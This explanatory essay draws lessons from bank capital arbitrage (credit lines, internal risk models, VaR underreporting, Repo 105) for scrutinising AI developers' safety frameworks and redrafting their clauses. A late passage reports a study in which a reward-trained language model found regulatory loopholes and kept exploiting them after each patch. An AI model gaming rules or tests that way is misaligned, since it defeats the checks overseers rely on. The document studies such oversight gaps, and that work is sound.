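A credit line is a promise to lend if the customer asks. Under Basel I, banks counted half of an unused line that ran for more than a year, so a line of $100 million to a company needed $4 million of capital. A line of up to one year needed no capital, so banks wrote lines lasting 364 days, which they could renew every year.

A 364-day line is a little safer for the bank than a longer one, because the bank can refuse to renew it if the customer gets into trouble. But one extra day does not add $4 million of risk. The loophole mattered most when banks used it with conduits, shell companies that bought loans and securities with money from short-term investors. Banks guaranteed these investors against loss, often through short credit lines. A bank needed $8 million of capital to hold $100 million of company loans on its own books, but could need none if a conduit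 held them, even though the bank still bore most of the risk.

Viral Acharya, Philipp Schnabl and Gustavo Suarez reported in 2013 that commercial banks had used conduits to hold $1.3 trillion of assets. When investors pulled out in 2007, most of the losses fell on the banks. The Basel committee had already started to narrow the gap with Basel II, published in 2004, which made banks count 20 percent of a short line. Its 2017 reforms made them count 40 percent of most lines, whatever their length. It took the committee 29 years to remove the advantage of choosing 364 days over 366.

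### Banks that estimate their own risk weights

Basel I required a bank to hold as much capital for a loan to a shaky company as for a loan to a solid one. Basel II let large banks set risk weights with their own models. The most important input is the borrower's probability of default, the chance that it will fail to pay within a year. The table uses the Basel II formula with standard values for the other inputs.

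| Bank's estimate of the chance of default | Risk weight | Capital for a $100 million loan |
|---|---|---|
| 1.00% | 92% | $7.4 million |
| 0.50% | 70% | $5.6 million |
| 0.25% | 49% | $4.0 million |
| 0.10% | 30% | $2.4 million |

A bank that lowers its estimate from 1 percent to 0.5 percent saves $1.8 million of capital. Lowering it from 0.5 percent to 0.25 percent saves almost as much, although the drop is half as large in percentage points. Banks therefore have the strongest incentive to lower their estimates for the borrowers that look safest.

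Germany offered an unusually good test of whether banks responded to this incentive. Of 1,603 German banks, 45 adopted the new approach, and they moved their loans to it one portfolio at a time as supervisors approved the models. During the transition, these banks estimated default probabilities for all their company loans, but only some of the estimates affected how much capital they had to hold. *The Limits of Model-Based Regulation* (Behn, Haselmann and Vig, 2021) compared the two kinds of estimate for the same company in the same year. The estimates that affected capital were 22 to 29 percent lower, which reduced the capital required for a typical loan by 12.5 to 17.5 percent.

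The lower estimates were also wrong. Between 2008 and 2012, banks put the average chance of default at 1.8 percent for loans where the estimate affected how much capital they needed and 2.6 percent for the others, but the first group defaulted more often in every year. If banks had used actual default rates, they would have needed €34.7 billion (76 percent) more capital for those loans. About €24 billion of that was for the borrowers the banks had rated safest.

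Banks could have understated the risk without lying. Behn and colleagues found no significant drop in the risk estimates for existing loans when a portfolio moved to the new approach, and supervisors could easily have noticed a drop there. The errors were larger in new loans. One innocent explanation is a winner's curse, in which the bank with the lowest risk estimate for a borrower offers the best terms and gets the business, so the records leave out the higher estimates of the banks that lost.

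The winner's curse doesn't easily explain two other findings. Banks with less capital gave lower risk estimates for the same company, and banks charged higher interest on the loans they reported as safer. The higher rates suggest that the banks knew about the extra risk, although rates can reflect other things too. Banks with more discretion, which estimated several inputs themselves instead of only the chance of default, also reported lower risk weights and had higher losses.

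American data show a similar pattern. When several banks share one large loan, each has to estimate the chance that the borrower will default. Plosser and Santos (2014), in *Banks’ Incentives and the Quality of Internal Risk Models*, compared 15 banks' estimates for 14,870 such loans from 2010 to 2013. Banks with less capital gave lower estimates. The gap between a bank with little capital and one with plenty could reach one percentage point, enough to change the risk-weighted value of a typical loan by 33 percent.

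Plosser and Santos found that a bank's risk estimates tended to be lower when its own capital was lower, even after they allowed for lasting differences between banks. Bolder managers who honestly see less risk therefore probably don't fully explain the low estimates at banks with little capital. The pattern was concentrated in loans to privately held companies, about which outsiders know less.

### Trading risk and back-testing

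For their trading, banks report value at risk (VaR), an estimate of the loss they should exceed on only 1 day in 100. Under rules the Basel committee introduced in 1996, a bank had to hold capital of roughly three times its VaR. Supervisors back-test the estimate by counting the days in the past year when the bank lost more than its VaR. With about 250 trading days, an accurate model should produce two or three such days. If there are five or more, the multiplier rises in steps from three, reaching four at ten days.

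Because a year is short, luck has a large effect on the result. An accurate model has about an 11 percent chance of five or more bad days. A model whose limit is exceeded twice as often as it should be has a 44 percent chance of four or fewer, which brings no penalty.

The cap on the multiplier creates another weakness. In the next table, a bank's true VaR is $100 million and its losses follow a bell curve.

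| VaR the bank reports | Expected bad days a year | Multiplier | Capital |
|---|---|---|---|
| $100 million | 2 or 3 | 3 | $300 million |
| $80 million | 8 | 3.75 | $300 million |
| $60 million | 20 | 4 | $240 million |

The penalty cancels the gain from a modest understatement, but a large understatement still saves the bank $60 million. Supervisors presume that a model with ten or more bad days is faulty and can order the bank to fix it, so a bank couldn't keep this up for long, but it still gets the saving before it pays the penalty.

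*The Strategic Underreporting of Bank Risk* (Begley, Purnanandam and Zheng, 2017) found that when a bank's capital falls, its losses exceed its reported value at risk (VaR) substantially more often in the next quarter. The first draft, from 2014, reported three times as many days with losses above VaR after a one-standard-deviation fall in capital. The paper also found more underreporting when the whole financial system was under strain. A summary in the World Economic Forum's *Is bank risk under-reported?* (2015) described banks' figures as "least informative precisely during periods when accurate risk measurement is most important".

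Back-testing revealed this underreporting but seems to have done little to stop it. In *Banks' Next Top Model*, Sizova (2022) collected data on how banks revise their models and concluded that the penalties only weakly encourage banks to improve them and do not deter misreporting.

### JPMorgan changes its model

JPMorgan's Chief Investment Office, which invested the bank's spare cash, also traded credit derivatives, contracts that pay out when borrowers default. In March 2013 the US Senate's Permanent Subcommittee on Investigations published a report on these trades.

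In mid-January 2012 the office's trades pushed the whole bank over its VaR limit of $125 million for four days in a row. The bank raised the limit to $140 million until 31 January and hurried through a new VaR model for the office. For 27 January, the old model put the office's VaR at $132 million and the new one at $66 million. The lower figure ended the breach without the office having to sell anything. The traders then made their positions much larger, and the bank eventually lost at least $6.2 billion.

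The office's staff had been working on a new model since 2011 because they thought the old one overstated risk. But the new model ran on spreadsheets that staff filled in by hand, and one formula divided by the sum of two numbers instead of their average. JPMorgan's own investigation concluded that this error had probably halved one measure of how much prices moved. In May the bank went back to the old model and corrected the office's average VaR for the first quarter from $67 million to $129 million.

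Another risk measure had given a better warning in late February, when it showed that the office could lose $6.3 billion in a year, very close to the final loss. The office's head of market risk wrote that the numbers looked like "garbage". The office had just received good news from the new model, and people near a limit tend to examine bad news about their position much harder than good news.

JPMorgan had dozens of government examiners assigned to it. The bank notified its supervisor, the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency, of both the breach and the expected drop in VaR, but the Senate report found that the agency did not follow up at the time.

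### Lehman's Repo 105

Investment banks often borrow through repurchase agreements, or repos. A bank sells bonds for cash and agrees to buy them back a few days later at a slightly higher price. This is in effect a loan, so accountants normally leave the bonds on the bank's balance sheet and record the cash it owes as a debt.

American accounting rules treated a repo as a sale if the bank had given up effective control of the bonds. One sign of control was receiving enough cash to buy replacements if the other party failed to return the bonds. Lehman Brothers therefore handed over $105 of bonds for every $100 of cash, and argued that $100 was too little to buy replacements, so it had given up control and made a sale. No American law firm would give Lehman the supporting legal opinion it needed, but a London firm did under English law, and Lehman moved bonds to its London subsidiary to use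 the opinion.

Just before the end of a quarter, Lehman exchanged bonds for cash in this way and used the cash to pay off other debts. Days later it borrowed again and took the bonds back. Anton Valukas, the court-appointed bankruptcy examiner, found that these deals removed about $50 billion from Lehman's balance sheet at the end of May 2008. Lehman reported net assets of 12.1 times its capital, but the figure would have been 13.9 without the deals.

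Valukas's main objection was that Lehman had told investors that its leverage was falling without saying how it had reduced it, so he did not need to decide whether Lehman had followed the accounting rule. In 2011 the accounting standards board removed the test that Lehman had relied on, so a borrower can no longer account for a loan as a sale by putting up extra bonds.

### How well the repairs worked

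**Approval by supervisors.** German supervisors had to approve every model that Behn and colleagues studied. Banks had to show they had used a model internally for at least three years, and then had to check it annually. The approved models were better than the others at identifying which borrowers were more likely to default, but they underestimated the overall level of risk. Supervisors examined hundreds of models one at a time and could not see the interest rates on individual loans.

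In 2017 the European Central Bank began a review of banks' models that involved about 100 staff and more than 200 on-site examinations. It reported in 2021 that the review had raised the banks' risk-weighted assets by about €275 billion, or 12 percent. With a capital requirement of 8 percent, the banks would need about €22 billion more capital.

Scrapping internal models altogether would have a drawback, since Bruno, Marino and Nocera found that analysts forecast earnings more accurately, and disagree less, for banks that rely more on them. Behn and colleagues doubt that supervisors could solve the problem by writing the models themselves, because banks would adapt to any model once capital requirements depended on it. Regulators have instead added simple rules that limit how much a bank can gain from a favourable estimate.

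**The leverage ratio** does not use risk weights. Under the international standard, a bank's core capital must be at least 3 percent of its total exposure, which is roughly its assets plus some of its commitments. If a bank has $1,000 billion of assets with an average risk weight of 25 percent, the risk-based rule requires $20 billion of capital (1,000 × 25% × 8%), but the leverage ratio requires $30 billion. Lowering the risk weights further would not reduce the capital this bank needs.

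Banks cannot easily manipulate the ratio through models, but some European banks manipulated it by reducing their repo business at the end of each quarter, when they had to report the ratio, and expanding it again afterwards. The Basel committee criticised this in 2018 and the next year required large banks to disclose daily averages for such business. The ratio also makes safe assets relatively expensive to hold, because it counts them the same as risky ones. American regulators therefore loosened their stricter version of the ratio for the largest banks in November 2025.

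**The output floor**, part of the 2017 reforms, lets a bank use its own models but stops its total risk-weighted assets from falling below 72.5 percent of what the standard weights would give. Suppose a bank has risk-weighted assets of 200 billion by the standard weights and 110 billion by its own models. The full floor is 145 billion, so its minimum capital rises from 8.8 billion to 11.6 billion.

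| | Status of the floor | Extra capital for this bank |
|---|---|---|
| European Union | 55% in 2026, rising to 72.5% in 2030 | None in 2026; 2.8 billion from 2030 |
| United Kingdom | Due to start at 60% on 1 January 2027 and reach 72.5% in 2030 | 0.8 billion in 2027; 2.8 billion from 2030 |
| United States | Regulators proposed it in 2023, then set that proposal aside; a 2010 law already bars large banks from using their models to go below the standard requirement | 7.2 billion |

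The American law in effect sets a floor of 100 percent, although its standard weights differ somewhat from the European ones. The European floor has barely begun to affect banks, so it is too early to judge.

The EU's version also has a gap. Until the end of 2032, a bank calculating the floor may apply a standard weight of 65 percent instead of 100 to loans to companies without a credit rating, provided it estimates the company's chance of default at 0.5 percent or less. Once the floor is fully in force, this would reduce the minimum capital for $100 million of such loans from $5.8 million to about $3.8 million. Because the bank uses its own model to estimate the chance of default, the exception brings back some of the discretion that the floor is meant to limit. Its defenders point out that most European companies have no credit rating and many of them are safe.

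### The economic substance doctrine

Tax law has a more general answer to such schemes. In 1928 Evelyn Gregory wanted to take valuable shares out of a company she owned without paying the tax on a dividend. Her lawyers created a new company, moved the shares into it, passed them to her and dissolved the company within days. The steps fitted the tax code's definition of a reorganisation, but in *Gregory v. Helvering* (1935) the US Supreme Court refused to treat them as one because the new company had no business purpose.

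Congress wrote the resulting doctrine into law in 2010. Where it applies, a transaction counts for tax purposes only if it meaningfully changes the taxpayer's economic position apart from its effect on federal income tax, and the taxpayer has a substantial purpose other than that effect. The penalty is 20 percent of the unpaid tax, or 40 percent if the taxpayer did not disclose the relevant facts.

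Repo 105 would probably fail a similar test for accounting. It left Lehman with much the same risks as an ordinary repo, cost more, and served mainly to improve its quarterly figures. JPMorgan's change of model might pass, because replacing a model that overstates risk is a legitimate purpose. A 364-day credit line is harder to judge, since the bank's right to refuse renewal has some value.

Like the purpose-based bans in the weapons conventions, the doctrine can catch schemes that nobody foresaw. But it makes the law less predictable, and it needs a judge independent of the taxpayer. AI developers who applied the same test to themselves would be judging their own motives.

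### How AI frameworks compare

An AI developer that reports a lower capability may need fewer safeguards, just as a bank that reports a lower chance of default needs less capital. The studies of banks suggest paying most attention to results just short of a threshold and to internal models that outsiders cannot test. These studies don't show that AI developers understate their results. Nobody has yet collected comparable estimates from several developers for the same model, as American supervisors did for loans shared by several banks.

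The winner's curse has a close parallel in AI testing. Suppose a company won't release a model that lies on more than 50 percent of a test's 1,000 questions. It trains ten versions, all with a true lying rate of 51 percent, and releases the one with the lowest score. The ten scores will differ by chance, and the lowest will be about 48.6 percent on average. The company will usually have a passing score to publish, even though every version is over the limit and nobody has cheated. Testing the chosen version again on new questions would remove most of this bias.

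JPMorgan changed its model much as some AI developers have changed their measurements. Anthropic, for instance, redefined its threshold for automated research twice in the months before it announced that it had met the threshold. The question to ask about any revision is whether a known model was about to meet the old clause. Asking it in January 2012 would have drawn attention to JPMorgan's new model. Outsiders can also see exactly how much difference that model made, because the bank had figures from both models for the same day. xAI published no such pair of figures when it modified its honesty test, so readers can't tell how much of Grok 4.20's improvement came from the model rather than the test.

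Lehman's quarter-end deals depended on a known reporting date. Anthropic's Risk Reports also describe the situation on a single date, which Anthropic chooses, and they need not cover a public model that it withdrew the day before. A withdrawn model can no longer do much harm, so this gap matters less than Lehman's did. It would matter more if Anthropic brought the model back soon afterwards.

Banks face much stronger outside control than AI developers do. Supervisors can inspect a bank's records, reject its models and order it to raise capital. JPMorgan paid four regulators $920 million over the 2012 losses, whereas SB 53 caps the fine for each violation at $1 million. But the JPMorgan case shows that inspectors with access can overlook a warning they have received.

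The largest difference is in the data. Behn and colleagues could study more than 230,000 observations of model-rated loans and see which borrowers defaulted. Suppose an AI company estimates that its models have a 1 in 1,000 chance of causing a catastrophe each year, but the true chance is 1 in 100. Ten years would pass without a catastrophe 90 percent of the time, compared with 99 percent if the estimate were right, so a decade without one would be almost no evidence for the lower figure.

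Banks have a milder version of this problem. The Basel II formula is meant to give a bank enough capital to survive all but the worst year in a thousand, but no bank has records long enough to check whether it does. Supervisors can only test the formula's inputs, such as default rates in ordinary years. AI developers could similarly let outsiders check their short-term predictions, such as how often attackers will get past a filter or how well the next model will score on a dangerous task. If a company's predictions were repeatedly too optimistic, outsiders would have good reason to doubt its estimates of rarer dangers.

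## Grading the findings and redrafting the clauses

A close reading of one framework can turn up dozens of possible loopholes. The company and its regulators need to know which ones matter, and a finding is more useful if it comes with better wording for the clause.

### Four questions for each finding

For each gap, the reader asks how much harm it would permit, how easily the company could use it, whether an outsider would notice, and whether another clause closes it. If another clause firmly closes the gap, it is not a finding, however bad it looks alone. Otherwise, harm sets the highest possible grade, and the other answers can lower it. Adding up scores would be misleading, because a firmly closed gap could still get a high total.

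Each finding should have the company's best reply beside it, because writing that reply forces the reader to look for the clause or fact that would prove the finding wrong.

| | OpenAI | Anthropic | Meta |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gap | In judging its safeguards, OpenAI may count the risk from rivals' models, so it could weaken a filter without announcing an exception | Anthropic must commission an external review only if it has concluded that a model is highly capable | In Meta's example of a high-risk hacking model, the model takes over a network without setting off any alert |
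| Harm permitted | High: weaker filters on a model that could help with weapons | Medium: a mistaken risk assessment could stand | High: a noisy but effective hacking model on sale |
| Ease of use | Easy: one internal judgement | Easy: Anthropic only has to leave the question open | Hard: Meta would have to disregard other evidence |
| Would outsiders notice? | Probably not | Partly: they would see that no review took place | Partly: they could test the released model |
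| Does another clause close it? | Partly: the competitor clause sets conditions for such changes | Partly: the Long-Term Benefit Trust may request a review | Mostly: the general standard covers any model that could "substantially contribute" to an attack |
| Best reply | The competitor clause would be pointless if OpenAI could bypass it | Anthropic has commissioned reviews it did not owe | The example illustrates the standard and does not limit it |
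| Grade | Serious | Moderate | Minor |

Careful readers could disagree about the first two grades. A lawyer would probably assume that OpenAI's competitor clause overrides the more general provision, which would leave only a verification problem and lower the grade to moderate. Someone who thinks an uncheckable condition offers little protection would keep it at serious. For Anthropic, readers could disagree about how much harm the gap does. An external review cannot block a release, but it may be the only independent check on the company's other judgements, and a reader who stresses this would call the gap serious.

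Some disagreement between reviewers is normal. Stelling and colleagues placed Meta slightly above Google DeepMind, whereas AI Lab Watch gave Google DeepMind 20 percent and Meta 5 percent. Much of the difference arises because AI Lab Watch also considered practices outside the frameworks. Stelling and colleagues published a quotation and their reasoning for every score, more than 100,000 words, so that others could check them. A shorter review can do the same for its few serious findings.

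### Common errors

The most common error is probably reading one clause in isolation. For example, someone who read only OpenAI's promise to halt development until it had "specified" safeguards would miss its separate requirement for safeguards during development.

Old versions of the frameworks also lead people into mistakes. Ayobami (2025), in *Towards Enforceable Frontier AI Safety Frameworks*, criticised Meta's "uniquely enable" standard and Anthropic's footnote about competitors. Both criticisms were fair in April 2025, but both companies have since replaced those versions. Specialists make mistakes with old versions too. In July 2026 Anterola and colleagues quoted Google DeepMind's September 2025 framework, three months after the company had replaced it.

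Another error is to treat every clause that calls for judgement as a loophole. *From Parliamentary Rhetoric to Enacted Law* (2026) reports that the language model Llama 3.3 flagged 312 ambiguities and loopholes in 20 Greek laws, about 16 per law. The largest group was vague terms such as "reasonable timeframe", which are not loopholes in themselves. Flagging every "appropriate" in a safety framework would likewise make the serious findings hard to spot.

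### Using language models to find loopholes

Nobody seems to have published a test of how well language models find loopholes in AI safety frameworks. The nearest evidence comes from tax law, statutes and other regulations.

In *Can LLMs Identify Tax Abuse?*, Blair-Stanek, Holzenberger and Van Durme (2025) collected 36 real schemes for avoiding American taxes and changed one step in each so that it could not work. They then asked models whether each broken scheme was at least potentially viable. OpenAI's o3 wrongly accepted 12 of the 36, Gemini 2.5 accepted 14, and Claude 4 accepted 20. OpenAI's o3 also accepted 35 of the 36 real schemes.

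Because most suspected loopholes are not real, a false-alarm rate of one in three can leave a reader with more false findings than real ones. Suppose a reader has 100 suspected loopholes and 10 are real. A model with o3's error rates would accept nearly all of the 10 and about 30 of the other 90, so only about a quarter of the accepted findings would be real.

Inventing schemes was harder than recognising them. Given the relevant law and a goal, o1-preview produced a fully working scheme in 11 of 36 attempts and Claude 3.5 in 7. One of o1-preview's schemes appeared to be new, but TaxProf Blog's *ChatGPT Generates a Novel Tax Strategy* (2026) reports that the researchers called it "probably a loser in court". They had graded it only against the extracts of law they gave the model, and a court would consider the rest of the law too.

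Sadler and Sherburn (2025), in *Legal Zero-Days*, tested whether models notice a planted flaw. Lawyers made small changes to real statutes, such as narrowing a definition so that duties many pages later no longer covered the intended conduct. The best of six models found the flaw in 10 percent of attempts. Diakopoulos (2026), in *Legal Zero-Days as a Novel Security Risk for AI Agents*, adds that the models had no tools or web search and that every model failed every attempt at four of the nine puzzles.

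The models in the tax and statute tests date from 2024 and 2025, and newer ones are much more capable, so their error rates are probably lower. A test from June 2026 had better results, even with a fairly small model. Liu, Mou and colleagues (2026), in *Large Language Models Hack Rewards, and Society*, took 32 sets of real rules that authorities had later tightened, and removed the amendments. They trained a model by rewarding plans that scored well in a simulation of the old rules, without telling it to look for loopholes. It rediscovered 61 percent of the loopholes that the amendments had closed, and 91 percent of its plans matched a real amendment. Without this training, the same model found 54 percent when it generated many plans at once.

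Those loopholes were already public, so the model's training data may have included some of them. The model also judged its own findings poorly. When Liu and colleagues asked it to review the loopholes it had found, it flagged only 37 percent as exploitative.

Models do better when they only have to check whether a document covers a required topic. In *A Systematic Evaluation of Traditional Privacy Policy Analysis Tools Against LLMs* (2026), the best setup for comparing privacy policies with European data protection rules reached an F1 score of 89.9 percent, a measure that accounts for both misses and false alarms. A model may therefore be quite reliable at filling in a commitment table but much less reliable at finding flaws in the commitments.

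A reader can measure a model's miss rate by planting flaws in copies of a framework, as Sadler and Sherburn did with statutes. If the model finds 12 of 20 planted flaws, it probably misses a good share of the real ones too. A person then has to check every finding against the whole framework.

*AIs Hacking the Law* (Schneier, November 2026) quotes researchers who used language models to find a "substantial number" of unrecorded vulnerabilities in German law. They gave no error rate there, and noted that courts block most exploits through interpretation. A company usually interprets its own framework, so a loophole that a court would close may stay open.

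### Precise rules and broad standards

The legal economist Louis Kaplow argued in *Rules Versus Standards* (1992) that rules and standards differ mainly in when their content is decided. Lawmakers decide what a rule requires before people act, whereas a judge decides what a standard required afterwards. Rules take more work to write, but standards take more work to apply, because people have to guess what they mean and a judge has to settle each case. Rules are therefore better for situations that recur often in much the same form, and standards for rare or varied ones.

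On this view, a framework should have precise rules for publishing reports and notifying the board, because these happen every few months. A standard is better for a model with an unfamiliar dangerous ability, because nobody can describe the ability well in advance. But Kaplow's argument assumes that someone impartial applies the standard. In most frameworks the company applies it, after seeing its model's test results and knowing what it would lose by being strict.

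The Federation of American Scientists' *Scaling AI Safely* recommends quantifying thresholds as far as possible, but warns that developers might then "check the boxes" instead of using judgement, and that the thresholds could quickly go out of date.

Trying to close every gap with another rule creates new problems, because each new definition adds terms to argue about and each list suggests that anything missing from it is allowed. Liu and colleagues saw something similar when they added a written patch after each successful exploit, for up to 100 rounds, and the model kept finding loopholes. Many of the later loopholes used the same mechanism as before but complied with the wording of the patches, which had targeted the visible tactic rather than the mechanism.

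Ayobami's proposal for regulators combines the two approaches. It lists tasks that would put a model in a given risk level, then adds any unlisted task "of equal complexity or safety consequence". The list makes the ordinary cases easy to check, and the added phrase covers new ones, much as the general-purpose criterion does in the weapons conventions.

### Five redrafted clauses

The first four redrafts tighten existing clauses and the fifth covers the whole framework. The numbers are illustrative.

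**A vague threshold.** Meta treats a model as high-risk if it could "substantially contribute to" a threat scenario. For biological weapons, Meta could write:

> A model is high-risk if it raises the share of novices who complete a set of dangerous laboratory tasks by 10 percentage points or more, compared with novices who have no AI, or if it gives similar help with any equally dangerous task. If our trial cannot rule out a rise of that size, we will treat the model as high-risk.

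The second sentence makes caution the default when the results are inconclusive. Suppose 5 percent of novices succeed without AI and 10 percent with the model, so the true rise is 5 points. With 100 people in each group, the margin of error is about 7 points either way, and the model would usually count as high-risk. With 400, the margin falls below 4 points, and the model would usually pass. Meta would have to pay for a larger trial or accept safeguards the model may not need. Trials also take months, and a better model may be ready before the results are.

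A developer could get around the redrafted clause by choosing tasks so hard, or giving people so little time, that almost everyone fails with or without the model. An outside body could set the tasks, but it would need expertise that few organisations have.

**A self-assessed trigger.** Anthropic's duty to commission an external review depends on its own conclusion that a model is highly capable. It could write instead:

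> A model counts as highly capable once either Anthropic or an outside evaluator chosen by the Long-Term Benefit Trust cannot rule out that the model has crossed the threshold. The evaluator will see the same evidence as our risk team and report within 30 days of receiving it.

A finding like METR's about the July models would then have been enough. The drawbacks are more false alarms and wider access to trade secrets. If Anthropic and the evaluator each had an independent 10 percent chance of raising a false alarm about a model, the chance that at least one did would be 19 percent.

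Anthropic could get round this clause by not running a test whose result it would have to share. The evaluator might also assess the company leniently, hoping to be chosen again, although the Trust's role reduces that risk.

**A competitor clause.** OpenAI could replace its present exception with this one:

> We will lower a safeguard because of a rival's model only if the rival has released that model and an outside evaluator agrees that overall risk will not meaningfully increase. We will announce the change beforehand, and it will expire after 90 days. We will not consider rivals' models in any other decision about safeguards.

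The last part closes a loophole graded as serious in the table above, the route through OpenAI's ordinary assessment of safeguards. OpenAI could lose customers to a less careful rival while it waited for the evaluator, and could not respond at all to a model the rival used only internally.

The developer could still renew the exception every 90 days and weaken the safeguards a little more each time, so the evaluator should compare every renewal with the original safeguards. More simply, the developer could set weak safeguards from the start and never need the exception.

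**An amendment power.** Anthropic now promises to publish changes by the day they take effect. A stricter version would be:

> A change that weakens any commitment will take effect 90 days after we publish it with a redline and our reasons. It will not apply to any model we began testing before publication.

Under this clause, Anthropic could not have relied on version 2.2 for Claude Opus 4, which it released eight days after narrowing its security standard. It would have had to meet the older standard or delay the model. That might have done little for safety if Anthropic was right that sophisticated insiders were not the main danger. Giving 90 days' notice of the February 2026 rewrite would have been much less of a burden, because its main advocate had been pushing for it for about a year.

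The most obvious way for a company to get around the notice period is to call a weakening a clarification. It could also publish a weaker version long before it had a model that needed the change, so that the period ended while nobody was paying attention.

**A clause against circumvention.** None of the four redrafts deals with a company that splits a dangerous ability between two models, or relabels a release as a test. A general clause could:

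> If an arrangement avoids a requirement of this framework but creates the risk the requirement was meant to prevent, we will apply the requirement anyway. Any employee may ask the outside evaluator to decide whether this clause applies.

A clause that forbids defeating the purpose of a requirement would make the company's obligations less predictable, and staff might bring the evaluator many weak cases. The company could also get around the clause by defining each requirement's purpose so narrowly that nothing would defeat it. The clause therefore works best in a framework that explains what each safeguard is for.

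### Does scrutiny reward vagueness?

The most serious objection to adversarial reading is that it punishes the companies that publish most. Suppose one company makes 100 promises, 10 of which have loopholes, and another makes 10 promises, 5 of which do. A critic who counts loopholes will find twice as many at the first company, although only a tenth of its promises have them, compared with half of the second company's. The first company's lawyers may conclude that it should promise less, and laws that penalise companies for breaking their own frameworks already give it a reason to do so.

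The objection has some force. Critics know about the gaps in Anthropic's Risk Reports because Anthropic publishes the reports, and several developers publish nothing comparable. Stelling and colleagues did not score the six companies that had promised a framework in Seoul but not published one, or Alibaba and DeepSeek, which had not made the promise. A reader who saw only the scores would notice Cohere in last place and might not think about DeepSeek.

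Uncritical readers reward vagueness. If a company gets as much praise for promising "appropriate safeguards" as a rival gets for a measurable promise, it has no reason to be precise. Stelling and colleagues expect public assessment to push companies to improve, because a company's reputation affects its hiring and its relations with regulators. They acknowledge that assessment may also encourage companies to make strong promises mainly for show.

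An adversarial reader can give credit for a measurable promise even when it has a loophole, and for problems that the company disclosed itself. The Federation of American Scientists took a similar approach to the early frameworks of Anthropic and OpenAI. It criticised them as underspecified, but also called them "net-positive" and treated their more demanding promises as a sign that the companies were serious. Sending the company a draft first lets it correct mistakes and replace the reply the reader wrote on its behalf with a better one.

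The reader should also ask the same questions of every company and count a missing answer as a finding. If Anthropic's duty to commission an external review gets a "moderate" because the duty depends on the company's own conclusion, a company with no such duty should get a worse grade. Developers without a framework should be included too, with the lowest grade on every question.
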